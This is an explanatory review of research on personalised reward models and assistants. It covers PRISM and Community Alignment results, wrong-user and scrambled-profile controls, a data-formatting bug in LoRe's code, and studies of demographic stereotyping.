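*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were and later rated them again. Their new ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones. The ratings apparently depended more on the occasion than on the annotator, so a model trained on each annotator's first ratings could have learned "individual" standards that had mostly disappeared by the second round.

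### General statements last longer than single choices

People's general statements about what they want look far more stable. In 2023, PRISM's participants described in their own words how an AI model should behave. About 22 months later, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them what they had written, and 92 percent agreed that the statements still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used these models daily rose from 5 to 32 percent.

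The way Kirk and colleagues asked the question probably made agreement more likely, because agreeing with a statement one wrote earlier is much easier than writing the same statement again without seeing it. When people were invited to edit their statements until the statements were right, 47 percent made changes, averaging 121 characters. Some only tidied the wording, but others added exceptions or replaced one rule with another.

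The same people were less consistent about particular conversations. In each trial, they talked to four models, then rated and ranked them in the same sitting. The highest-rated model was also ranked first only 69 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the answers clearly contain information, but people's favourites often differed between rating and ranking.

The vagueness of the statements could explain much of this contrast. Common themes include honesty, politeness and freedom from bias. Few people will stop wanting an honest assistant, but that preference doesn't help to choose between two honest answers, and it hardly distinguishes one user from another.

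General preferences can also be stable for the better reason that errors cancel out over many answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people retook a set of questionnaires after two weeks. They gave the same answer to only 58 percent of the questions in a personality test, yet their overall trait scores correlated at 0.88 with the earlier ones. A correlation that high requires people to differ from one another and to keep roughly the same relative positions. An assistant might similarly get a reliable estimate of a user's taste for brevity from dozens of choices that are each unreliable.

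The 92 percent figure includes no such comparison between people. Kirk and colleagues could have made one by also asking participants whether a stranger's statement represented their own preferences. If most participants had said it did, the statements would be stable mainly because almost anyone could agree with them.

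## Do user-specific models predict choices they have not seen?

If people have stable tastes, a model that learns a person's taste from some of their choices should predict the rest better than a model trained on everyone's choices together. Researchers can test this on existing data by hiding some of the choices, fitting both models to the others, and counting how many hidden choices each model predicts correctly. On real people's choices between AI responses, user-specific models have so far improved accuracy by a few percentage points at best, and sometimes not at all.

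### PRISM and Community Alignment

Most of this work uses PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial where they live. Participants scored the models' replies to their opening message, then continued with the model they had rated highest, which offered two replies at a time.

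Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same replies. Someone who favoured cautious replies may prefer caution in general, or may have asked about a sensitive topic such as abortion rather than about recipes. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. PRISM therefore offers little evidence of whether a person prefers long or short answers, one of the most obvious preferences to personalise for.

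Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries, some of whom made hundreds of comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues used a sample of 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons, roughly ten times as many per person as in PRISM.

### Shared directions and personal weights

Most personalised reward models combine shared directions with personal weights, as Eldagla and colleagues' does. For user u, prompt x and response y, the score is

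r_u(x, y) = w_u1·φ_1(x, y) + w_u2·φ_2(x, y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x, y)

Each function φ gives the response's score on one shared direction. Suppose φ_1 measures brevity and φ_2 warmth, and response A scores 2 points higher than B on brevity but 1 point lower on warmth. For a user with weights of 1 and 0.5, A scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points higher overall, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives about an 82 percent chance that the user picks A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 1, A scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points lower overall, and the chance falls to about 35 percent.

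K is often around 10, so the model has to estimate only about ten numbers per person. Even ten can be too many to estimate for someone who has made only a few choices. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train the starting weights so that a few small adjustments will fit them to a new user.

### Switching off the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues call their version Reward Basis Decomposition. It splits each user's weights into a shared term and a personal departure from it, so they could switch off the personal part of a fitted model without changing anything else. They started from Skywork, an existing reward model that represents each response as 4,096 numbers. They then fitted the shared directions, shared weights and personal departures together, with a penalty on large values, and held out 20 percent of the conversation turns for the final test.

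On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67 percent of the hidden choices, compared with 64 percent for Skywork. The whole improvement came from learning preferences the participants had in common. Setting every personal departure from those shared preferences to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 points between runs.

The personal terms still didn't help when the researchers removed the penalty on large values, so the penalty was not the reason. The terms also didn't help for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 with at least 250.

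Eldagla and colleagues then fitted the model to 140 users and tried to adapt it to 60 new ones by learning only their personal terms. Skywork alone predicted 63.8 percent of these users' hidden choices.

| Choices seen from each new user | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

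The personal weights never helped. The losses with 5 or 10 choices are about as large as the variation between runs, but we would expect them if the model were fitting noise.

LoRe, an earlier method that Bose and colleagues released in 2025, overfitted much more. It reproduced 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but predicted only 61 percent of the hidden ones, fewer than Skywork did.

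The preferences that participants shared also depended on the dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, a shared model fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own model (67.0 against 67.2 percent). But a shared model fitted to PRISM predicted only 60 percent of choices in Community Alignment, while Skywork predicted 64 percent. The two projects had different participants, prompts and AI models, and any of these differences could explain the weaker predictions.

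### Preferences planted on purpose

A method could also show no benefit because it cannot detect personal preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, who each liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. In one run, a single model for everyone predicted 52 percent of the hidden choices, barely better than guessing, while models fitted to each user predicted 91 percent. Over four runs, a user's own model beat another user's by 0.40 on average. In PRISM and Community Alignment, that advantage was about zero.

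They also injected a preference into the real PRISM data by dividing the users into two groups with opposite tastes and altering the numbers representing the responses to match. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so a PRISM-sized history was enough to recover a preference that strong.

These controls rule out a broken method, but they were much easier than the real task. The artificial users never made mistakes, which made them far more consistent than real people, and the tests left out pairs that a user would have found nearly equal. The weakest preference injected into PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between a chosen and a rejected response, so we don't know whether the method would have detected a preference a tenth of that size.

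A more serious limitation is that the researchers built the planted tastes from Skywork's own numbers, so these tastes can't show whether the numbers leave out a quality that some people care about. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to the right taste.

The Community Alignment result still puts a rough limit on how much this method could improve predictions on that dataset. If the models with and without personal terms disagreed on 5 percent of the 9,010 test choices, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.24 percentage points. A true gain of more than half a percentage point would probably have been visible.

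### Brackets that gave the answer away

A formatting error had inflated LoRe's accuracy on hidden choices. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected response therefore reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it, and the model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Correcting the error cut accuracy from about 0.98 to 0.59, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. The LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their published accuracy.

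Hiding choices from the model did not reveal the problem, because the hidden pairs had the same brackets. Testing on new users would not have revealed it either. Swapping one user's weights for another's might have, since the brackets indicated the right answer whoever the user was. The 98 percent accuracy was also hard to believe, because people in the small study that repeated comparisons after three days chose the same answer only 68 percent of the time.

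A second error in the code affected the baseline. The code was supposed to extract the part of the original reward model that scores responses, but it took a column of numbers from an internal layer instead. Anyone using this baseline would have compared LoRe with an arbitrary direction that was not meant to measure quality.

### Models that do report gains

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) is the closest positive counterpart to Eldagla and colleagues' test. Its method also gives each user weights on shared functions, but it estimates both the user's preferences and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate is more uncertain for users with few or conflicting choices, and pairs on which the shared functions disagree have less influence in training.

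After training on 623 PRISM users, the method correctly predicted 61.6 percent of choices by 623 other users, given about ten past choices from each. In the same test, a pooled model scored 60.2 percent and LoRe scored 59.7 percent.

The 1.4-point gain is for real people the model had never seen, but it may not come from learning their individual preferences. Replacing the special training loss with the ordinary one cut accuracy to 58.1 percent, below the pooled model, so the result depends heavily on how the shared functions are trained. Lee and colleagues removed or replaced five parts of their method one at a time, but none of these tests gave every user the same weights, so they don't show how much the individual weights contribute. Their lead over the best competing personalised method was also largest when they had only one past choice from each user, which is very little evidence of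 anyone's taste. Better shared functions could explain that, or the competitor may have overfitted to the single choice.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe users in words instead of weights. The model reads three of a user's past choices, infers what the user would want in the current situation, writes a weighted list of criteria and scores two responses against it. It predicted users' choices correctly 65.3 percent of the time on PRISM, compared with 63.3 percent for a pooled reward model built on the same language model. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models on their own questions, it was correct 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the pooled model. Averaging 24 scorings per response, some based on similar users, raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 68.1 percent on PRISM and 75.9 percent on Chatbot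 Arena.

These were real choices by 720 PRISM users and 131 Chatbot Arena users. But the pooled model produced a score directly, while P-GenRM had extra training to reason in writing first, so some of its gain may come from better reasoning. A smaller test, on 15 percent of the PRISM data, used OpenAI's o3 model as the judge throughout. o3 was right 62.4 percent of the time with no information about the user, 64.0 percent when it first inferred a persona, and 64.2 percent when it saw the user's own instructions for how an AI should behave. This suggests that the user information added about two percentage points.

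P-GenRM also needed enough history. On Chatbot Arena, versions that used one, two, three and four past choices scored 59.8, 64.6, 72.7 and 72.5 percent, and the versions with one or two choices did worse than the pooled model. The rise from one choice to three would be hard to explain if the model did not use the user's history, but it is odd that the third choice added eight points and the fourth added nothing.

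To test reward models on new users, Zhang and colleagues used LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Its users had not chosen between answers, so three language models scored the answers of six AI systems against each user's criteria. The researchers then measured how closely each reward model's ranking of the six systems matched the ranking from those scores. P-GenRM's average rank correlation over three subjects was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general model. With only six systems to rank, swapping two neighbours can change one correlation by 0.057, or the average by 0.019. P-GenRM's lead of 0.019 was the smallest difference this test could show.

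### Opinions are easier to predict

The clearest evidence that individuals differ predictably comes from a different task, predicting people's answers to survey questions. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 200 most active respondents from each of several American surveys. It first trained a model on everyone's answers, then added a small set of parameters for each person. It tested each person's own model on questions that model had not trained on, but all of the people had already appeared in the training data.

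In a survey on gender and leadership, a model with no information about the respondents predicted their answers correctly 45.8 percent of the time. Adding a written profile of each person, based on demographics and ten of their other answers, raised accuracy to 63.9 percent. Using person-specific parameters instead of a profile gave 63.3 percent, and using both gave 68.3 percent. People's opinions are evidently consistent enough for some of their answers to predict others.

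The parameters added less on top of a profile when Aplaud was compared with stronger models. Aplaud beat the best of five shared models, all of which were also given the profile, by 0.6 to 6.1 points across five surveys. With a different underlying language model, one of the shared models beat Aplaud by ten points on one survey. Li and colleagues also tried several values of one setting and reported the best result, which could have inflated the smaller gains because the tests in some surveys had only about 600 answers each.

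As in the other studies, personalizing from a short history could make predictions less accurate than those of a shared model. With only a tenth of each person's training data, which would be a few answers, Aplaud was right 63.3 percent of the time on gender and leadership, compared with 65.2 percent for the shared model. On trust in science, Aplaud was right 69.1 percent of the time and the shared model 72.1 percent.

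Knowing someone's opinions is not enough to predict which AI response they will prefer. Two people who disagree about women in leadership may both want a balanced, well-written answer.

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. For Aplaud it shows the survey with the median gain over the best shared model.

| Study and data | Users | What the test held out | Best shared model | Personalised model |
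|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment, 50 choices per new user | Real | Users | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | Real | Users | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, selected PRISM data | Real | Choices | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Li and colleagues, survey on trust in science | Real | Questions | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated | Users | 90.5% | 95.1% |

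### A benchmark without the users' own choices

The 2,830 pairs of responses in *Personalized RewardBench* start from questions that real people asked on Stack Exchange, each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one response that met those wishes and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the responses met the wishes, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The people who had asked the questions did not choose between the responses, so reward models' low scores on the benchmark may not show that the models are missing a large personal signal.

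A model that received no information about the user got the best score, 75.94 percent, partly because most readers would share some of the personal wishes. The better-matched responses also scored higher for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 compared with 4.3 to 4.6.

Reward models became less accurate when given a person's past questions. When the researchers trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without any user profile. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the prompt included the person's actual wishes, so knowing what someone wants helps much more than guessing it from their history.

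The benchmark also includes only one question per person, so it can't separate a lasting preference from a need specific to that occasion. Someone planning a trip with a toddler needs different advice from someone travelling alone, but this doesn't make them a different type of user.

### What similar users and demographic labels add

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the histories of similar users help predict a person's choices. They grouped users into 50 clusters by inferred preferences. On PRISM, averaging 16 scorings based on the user's own history gave 66.7 percent accuracy. Adding eight scorings based on similar users' histories raised it to 68.1 percent. But averaging 32 scorings based on the user's own history gave 67.7 percent, so most of the improvement may have come from averaging more scorings.

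When the model had only similar users' histories, not the user's own, accuracy fell to 57.7 percent, well below the pooled model's 63.3 percent. This suggests that the clusters miss much of what matters about an individual, although a description based on someone else's conversations could also mislead the model, whereas having no description would not.

Demographic labels improved predictions very little. When Zhang and colleagues added them to the prompts of two untrained Llama models, accuracy on PRISM rose from 52.0 to 53.0 percent for the smaller model and from 54.0 to 54.2 percent for the larger. In the smaller test with o3, it rose from 62.4 to 63.3 percent. These results measure how well language models use such labels, so real differences between groups could be larger. PRISM is not ideal for measuring those differences because some groups were more likely to raise certain topics,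 as Kirk and colleagues found. If older people rate replies differently, the reason may be their tastes or the questions they asked.

### How the results could fit together

The amount of data per person explains some of the disagreement. Suppose half of all users prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, and each choice follows the user's taste 60 percent of the time. A single model for everyone can only guess, so it is right 50 percent of the time. After nine choices, the majority points to the user's true taste with probability

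P(5 or more of 9) ≈ 0.73

A model that follows the majority will then predict new choices with accuracy

0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4 ≈ 0.55

It gains 5 points, half of the 10 it would gain from knowing the taste for certain. If only one user in five preferred casual answers, following the majority would do worse than giving everyone formal answers (55 percent versus 56 percent). Small gains on PRISM are therefore compatible with larger differences between people. But this can't explain the result for Community Alignment users with more than 200 comparisons, because tastes this simple should have been easy to identify from that many comparisons.

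The numerical representation of the responses may explain more. Eldagla and colleagues kept Skywork's representation fixed. Skywork was trained to predict preferences that people broadly share, so it may have learned to ignore qualities on which people disagree. Lee and colleagues retrained the underlying language model along with the shared functions, and P-GenRM reads the text itself, so both could detect more of these qualities.

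Tastes may also depend on the situation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. Reward Basis Decomposition gives that person one fixed set of weights, so the two preferences could cancel out. P-GenRM instead generates new criteria for every question. If this explains P-GenRM's gains, an assistant would need to know the user's situation as well as their type.

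The choice of test items matters too. Zhang and colleagues used versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena that other researchers had filtered for difficult cases that seemed especially suited to personalisation. The pooled model trained on the unfiltered data, so the test may have favoured cases where its predictions were least useful. Lee and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-scored replies in each exchange, which removes many near-ties. Both choices are reasonable for detecting a weak signal, but they don't measure how much an assistant would gain across everyday requests. PRISM itself leans towards values and controversial topics, where Kirk and colleagues expected people to disagree.

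Personalisation looks much easier with simulated users than with real ones. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user's taste is a weighted mixture of ten reward models' scores, and the user always picks the response with the higher mixed score. Lee and colleagues' method assumes a form of taste close to this mixture. On the most diverse of these simulated populations, the method cut the error rate from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, removing nearly half the errors. On PRISM's new users, it cut the error rate from 39.8 to 38.4 percent, removing about one error in 28.

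## What happens when the profile belongs to somebody else?

A user's history may help an assistant predict their choices only because it shows what a normal answer looks like, which anybody's history would do. The wrong-user control tests this by replacing the user's history with another person's and keeping everything else the same. If accuracy falls, the assistant seems to have been using something specific to the user.

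Another person's history differs in topic as well as in taste. Suppose a model has to classify an article about a new budget, and the researchers replace a history full of politics with one full of football. The model may do worse because the new history is off topic, even if the topic was all it had learned about the user from the original.

A stranger's history can also mislead the model. If we measure accuracy with the user's own history, with a stranger's and with none, the drop is the sum of a benefit and a harm:

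own − stranger's = (own − none) + (none − stranger's)

Only the difference between "own" and "none" is a benefit to the user. The rest is harm from using the wrong history, which an assistant with the right history would not cause.

### Sorting the news

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and the harm separately. They used a task from LaMP, a common set of tests for personalised language models. In this task, a model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. They trained three copies of a system that compresses this history for a fixed language model, and tested them on 1,605 articles from 323 users.

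| What the model received | Accuracy | Compared with the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% | |
| An artificial history with the same categories and similar text | 78.4% | −0.9 |
| No history, after training without histories | 77.1% | −2.3 |
| The categories of the user's own articles, without the text | 76.7% | −2.7 |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% | −3.6 |
| No history, after training with histories | 74.5% | −4.8 |
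| A random user's history | 69.2% | −10.1 |
| The categories of a random user's articles, without the text | 68.0% | −11.4 |

Performance fell by 10.1 points when the model was given a random user's history instead of the right one. A model that had never seen a history did only 2.3 points worse than the one using the right history. Nearly 8 of the 10.1 points were therefore harm from the wrong history, so the full drop overstates how much the right history helps.

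How researchers measure accuracy without a history also matters. Hiding the history from a model trained to use one lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, about twice the real benefit of having a history. Training had made that model dependent on a history, so it was less accurate without one than a model that had never had one.

Most of the penalty seems to come from topic. When the model received only the six category labels, swapping the user's labels for a random user's lowered performance by 8.7 points, or 86 percent of the full penalty. This doesn't prove that the model relied on categories when it also had the text, because it had never trained on labels alone. The model wasn't simply choosing the most common category in the history, since that rule is right only 43.6 percent of the time. However, compared with hiding the user's history, showing it added 9.7 points on articles whose category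 already appeared in the history and nothing on the others.

Romanova and colleagues then tried replacements closer in topic. The closest were artificial histories assembled from other users' articles with the same categories and similar text. Each combined articles from nearly six people on average, yet the user's own history was only 0.9 points better. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8 points by one method, and from −0.3 to 2.1 by a more cautious one that treated the three copies as the sample.

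The difference between someone who writes mostly about politics and someone who covers football is real, and it helps predict the category of each person's next article. But it doesn't show whether either person wants jargon, short answers or a warmer tone. Close matching could also remove some real differences in taste, if people with similar tastes write about similar things.

### Users the model has not met

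Nearly all the 323 users also appeared in the training data, so the model could have learned to recognise them. If it recognised a history as belonging to someone who usually wrote about sport, it could predict "sport" without learning anything general about how histories relate to preferences. Always predicting each user's most frequent category from the training data was right 67.5 percent of the time.

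Another experiment shows how such recognition might work. Romanova and colleagues trained new copies of the model, always pairing each user with the history of the same similar stranger. These copies were right 78.9 percent of the time, almost as often as copies trained on the users' own histories. When the copies trained on strangers' histories were given the users' own instead, their accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. The model may have used the stranger's history to identify the user and recall that user's habits. It could also have learned something from the topics of the stranger's articles, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

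A label that only identifies a user doesn't help with users the model hasn't seen, so the researchers also trained models on half of the users and tested them on both halves.

| Replacement for the user's own history | Points lost, users seen in training (95% interval) | Points lost, held-out users (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
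| A similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| An artificial history with the same categories and similar text | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| No history, after training with histories | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For held-out users, performance was 7.9 points worse with a random user's history than with their own, but that alone doesn't show that the model had learned to personalise for new people. Compared with a similar user's history, their own gave an advantage of 0.65 points. This result is inconclusive because the true advantage could be zero or about 2 points, which is nearly as large as the whole benefit of having a history in the main experiment. These models also learned from half as many users, which may have made them worse at using any history.

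A smaller test on tagging films gave a similar result. On 692 requests from held-out users, the model was right 50.0 percent of the time with the user's own history, 50.1 percent with a similar user's and 49.6 percent with a random user's, but 45.1 percent when the researchers hid the history. Having a history raised accuracy by nearly five points, and whose history it was made little difference. The test used only one trained model and did not compare it with one trained without histories. On four other LaMP tasks, which included rating products and writing headlines, this system did about equally well with the right history and a random one.

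### Do a few users get most of the benefit?

The average benefit could be small even if a few people benefited a lot, so Romanova and colleagues calculated the difference between using each user's own history and using a random one. The 10% of users with the largest differences accounted for about half of the total, as if personalisation mattered a great deal to a small minority.

But each user had only about five test articles, so a single article could move a user's accuracy by 20 points. The researchers used a permutation test to find out how much concentration chance alone would produce. For every article, they recorded whether the model was right with each history, then pooled these results and randomly reassigned them to users. Each user received as many results as before, but the reassignment removed any real differences between users. They repeated this 2,000 times.

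They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone's difference is the same size and close to one when a few people account for nearly all the total. The real data gave 0.761 and the shuffled data 0.758. The apparent minority of strongly affected users is therefore about what we would expect if everyone had the same underlying benefit.

The differences varied slightly more between real users, with a standard deviation of 0.323 compared with 0.294 after shuffling. On these figures, about 83 percent of the variance would have appeared even if users did not differ. The excess appeared in all six runs the researchers analysed but was statistically significant in only three. Some of the variation may be real, but it could reflect how badly each user's random replacement happened to fit rather than how much each user gains from their own history.

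### Records that strangers could not fully replace

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a personal signal. The study used six LaMP tasks, including writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets. Its language model was not trained on the users, so it could not have memorised anyone's habits. A separate, smaller model chose which past records to put in the prompt.

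In most tasks, a record pairs a situation with the user's response to it, such as an article with the headline they gave it. Liu and colleagues replaced these records with other users' records, matched on content, length, date and relevance to the request. The matching ignored the other users' responses, so the topic stayed much the same while the response could differ.

They then measured how much the records raised the log-probability of the user's real answer, averaged over tokens (words or parts of words).

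| Records in the prompt | Gain per token over no history |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| Other users' records with matching content | 0.024 |
| The user's own, with situations and responses shuffled | 0.018 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole history | 0.005 |

For a ten-token answer, the user's own records would make the right answer about 1.5 times (e^0.41) as likely as it would be with no history. Matched records from strangers would make it about 1.3 times as likely. So strangers' records could supply about 59 percent of the gain, and the other 41 percent depended on using the right person's records. Swapping the whole history would have suggested that 88 percent depended on the right person.

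The 41 percent may not all reflect taste. A scientist probably reuses technical terms from paper to paper that a stranger writing on the same subject doesn't use. The model that chose the records had also learned to favour ones that beat their matched replacements, so the chosen records were probably more personal than typical ones. But the comparison left out the 12.5 percent of records that had too few good matches, and those may have been the most distinctive. Liu and colleagues don't treat the comparison as showing a causal effect of who the user is. In any case, the practical difference was small. On a quality index that set the user's own records at 100, the matched replacements scored 99.1.

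This result is compatible with the news experiment because writing a headline leaves more room for personal style than categorizing an article. Results also varied by task in an earlier study that Romanova and colleagues cite. In that 2024 study, Wu and colleagues found that relevant items from other users improved results on two LaMP tasks and worsened them on four.

### Scrambled profiles and an artificial judge

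Researchers can also swap the profile that a judge sees. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI assistant. Each came with a profile covering the user's age, region, schooling, stage of life, phone price, use of AI and feedback habits. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile, and a judge compared the two answers.

The judge preferred the answer written without a profile 62.5 percent of the time when it did not see the user's profile, and 54.8 percent when it did. Scrambling the profiles among users removed 57 percent of this 7.7-point shift, so about 4.4 points depended on the judge having the right profile. The other 3.3 points appeared even with a wrong profile, perhaps because it was often partly right. Nearly two-thirds of the users seldom or never gave feedback, for instance, so many scrambled profiles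 would still have described that habit correctly.

The judge was a reward model. The scrambling test shows that its verdicts depended on the profile's contents, but not that the users would have agreed with those verdicts. For example, if the assistant and the judge both associate older people with simple explanations, the judge can score the assistant's simple explanations highly even when real older users want something else.

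Hong and colleagues checked the judge against 800 pairs of answers for which they knew the real user's choice. It picked the user's choice 76.9 percent of the time without a profile and 81.9 percent with one. Reversing every part of the profile changed its accuracy by 7.3 points, while adding text with no information changed it by 0.1 points. This is some of the better evidence that a coarse profile can help predict real choices.

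Most of the improvement came from 200 pairs in which the better answer suited the user's preferred style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 62 to 76 percent. Hong and colleagues had sorted the pairs by why one answer was better, so style was already known to matter in these cases. Human annotators who reviewed the pairs without seeing any profiles matched the users' choices 82.7 percent of the time, about as often as the judge did with a full profile. The profile may have helped the judge mainly by making up for its poor predictions of what people in general like.

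Even when the assistant had the right profile, the judge preferred the answer written without one more often than not. Most assistants shortened their answers when they had a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the worse the judge rated them. GPT-5.5, which did not consistently shorten its answers, was the only assistant whose answers written with a profile won for all five types of user, grouped by feedback habits. Profiles were also less useful once a conversation was under way, presumably because the user had already shown what they wanted. The judge preferred the answer written with a profile 50.2 percent of the time when there was no earlier conversation and 41.2 percent when there was.

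### Guessing someone's values from demographic labels

When a profile contains only demographic labels, the assistant may treat everyone as a typical member of their group. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, looked for this using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as family, religion and politics. They asked seven language models to answer 55 of the survey's questions, with and without profiles of 1,000 respondents. Each profile gave the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

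Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. The average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and each person's own rose from 0.584 without a profile to 0.613 with one. For the larger of two Llama models, it rose from 0.336 to 0.605.

Zhong and colleagues also calculated a homogenisation rate, which is the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. If a random member of the same group replaces the model, the rate is about 50 percent. When the models were given profiles, the rate was 81 percent for GPT-5.1 and 83 percent for the larger Qwen model, but 28 percent for the smaller Llama model.

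To check whether the group labels were responsible, the researchers shuffled them among people 10,000 times for each model and attribute. In five models, the rate was significantly higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones for all six attributes. They conclude that these models became more accurate by stereotyping people and overlooking their individual differences.

The numbers don't establish that. Suppose people in a group give answers to some question with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. If the model knows only the group and guesses c for everyone in it, its expected squared error is

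σ² + (μ − c)²

The best guess is therefore the group average, which leaves an error of σ². Copying the answer of a random group member would double the error to 2σ², but would give a homogenisation rate of about 50 percent, the same as real people. The best guess has a rate close to 100 percent, so we should expect a high rate from a model that makes good use of very little information.

The models' answers without a profile show the same problem. A model with no profile gives everybody the same default answers, which preserves no individual differences, but the homogenisation rate was still about 50 percent. The shuffling test also doesn't separate stereotyping from accurate guessing. It shows that the labels moved the answers towards the right groups, as they should.

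Exaggeration is a better sign of stereotyping. A model that guessed every group's average correctly would reproduce the real differences between groups. Four of the seven models made those differences 40 to 77 percent too large, including the larger Qwen model at 46 percent. GPT-5.1 made them about 5 percent too small, although its homogenisation rate was almost as high. One smaller Qwen model became less accurate with profiles while its homogenisation rate rose to 69 percent, which does look like misuse of the labels.

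Zhong and colleagues found that the models stayed further from the group averages when they received a conversation instead of a list of labels. The average homogenisation rate fell from 66 to 44 percent. But the answers became less accurate in all five models that profiles had helped. GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.539 after a chat about careers and 0.574 after one about investments, compared with 0.584 when it had no information about the person.

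The reason may be that another language model had written the user's side of these chats from the same demographic profile. The chats contained no new evidence about the person's values, so moving away from the group average could only add differences between people that weren't real. The researchers also tried 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three of the four models they tested again moved away from the averages. They measured only how far the answers were from the averages, not whether the answers came closer to what those users believed.

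Their concern is still fair when a person is unlike the rest of the group. A group average is the best guess only until the assistant learns something more specific, and an assistant that is accurate on average can still serve people with unusual views badly.

### How little the labels add

In the same data, labels appear to add little to a good default. Without a profile, the smaller Qwen model reached a correlation of 0.599, while the best result from any model with a profile was 0.617. The average answers of all 1,000 people would be a stronger uniform baseline and could narrow or close the gap.

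Earlier work had suggested something similar. Zhong and colleagues cite 2024 research by Beck and colleagues and by Mukherjee and colleagues in which the effect of demographic prompts varied with the model and the wording. They also cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which language models failed to predict individuals' values from demographics.

*PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,095 people in the United States about their reactions to public health posters. The researchers then gave a Llama model partial profiles, which could include demographics, personality scores and some of the person's other answers. The model predicted the exact rating 16.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for a random baseline. After training on the survey, it was right about 2.4 times as often, but much of that improvement could have come from learning how people in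 general rate such posters.

These results are for older models, and newer ones may use the labels better. But no model can infer differences from labels that don't predict them.

### One identity, several cues

An assistant that had learned how women and men differ should behave in much the same way whichever cue indicates that a user is a woman. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with six cues to the same identity. Four of the cues gave a typical name or stated the identity outright, either in the user's message or in the instructions before it. The other two were an earlier conversation written by a real person and one written by a language model. The researchers combined these cues with ten identities, defined by gender, ethnicity or age, and with 1,666 questions and writing tasks, and collected more than 10 million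 responses.

On average, a model's responses for a given identity correlated strongly across the cues, but the differences between identities were less consistent. A comparison of men and women could give different results depending on whether the model saw a name, a statement or a conversation. More explicit cues generally produced larger differences, and no single cue consistently reproduced the effect of a real conversation.

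In one example, a Gemma model answered a yes-or-no health question. Without any cue, it said yes.

| Cue | Woman | Non-binary person | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about the user in the third person | No | Yes | No |
| Statement by the user | No | No | No |
| Name | No | No | Yes |
| Earlier conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(For names, the middle column shows gender-neutral names.) Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's identity, so these differences were errors.

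A name only suggests someone's gender, so it should have a weaker effect than a statement, but that can't explain why the two favoured different people in this example. Earlier conversations have the same flaw as the simple wrong-user control, because a man's chat history and a woman's may cover different topics. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations for each identity and did not control their topics, so an apparent gender difference could be a difference in topic.

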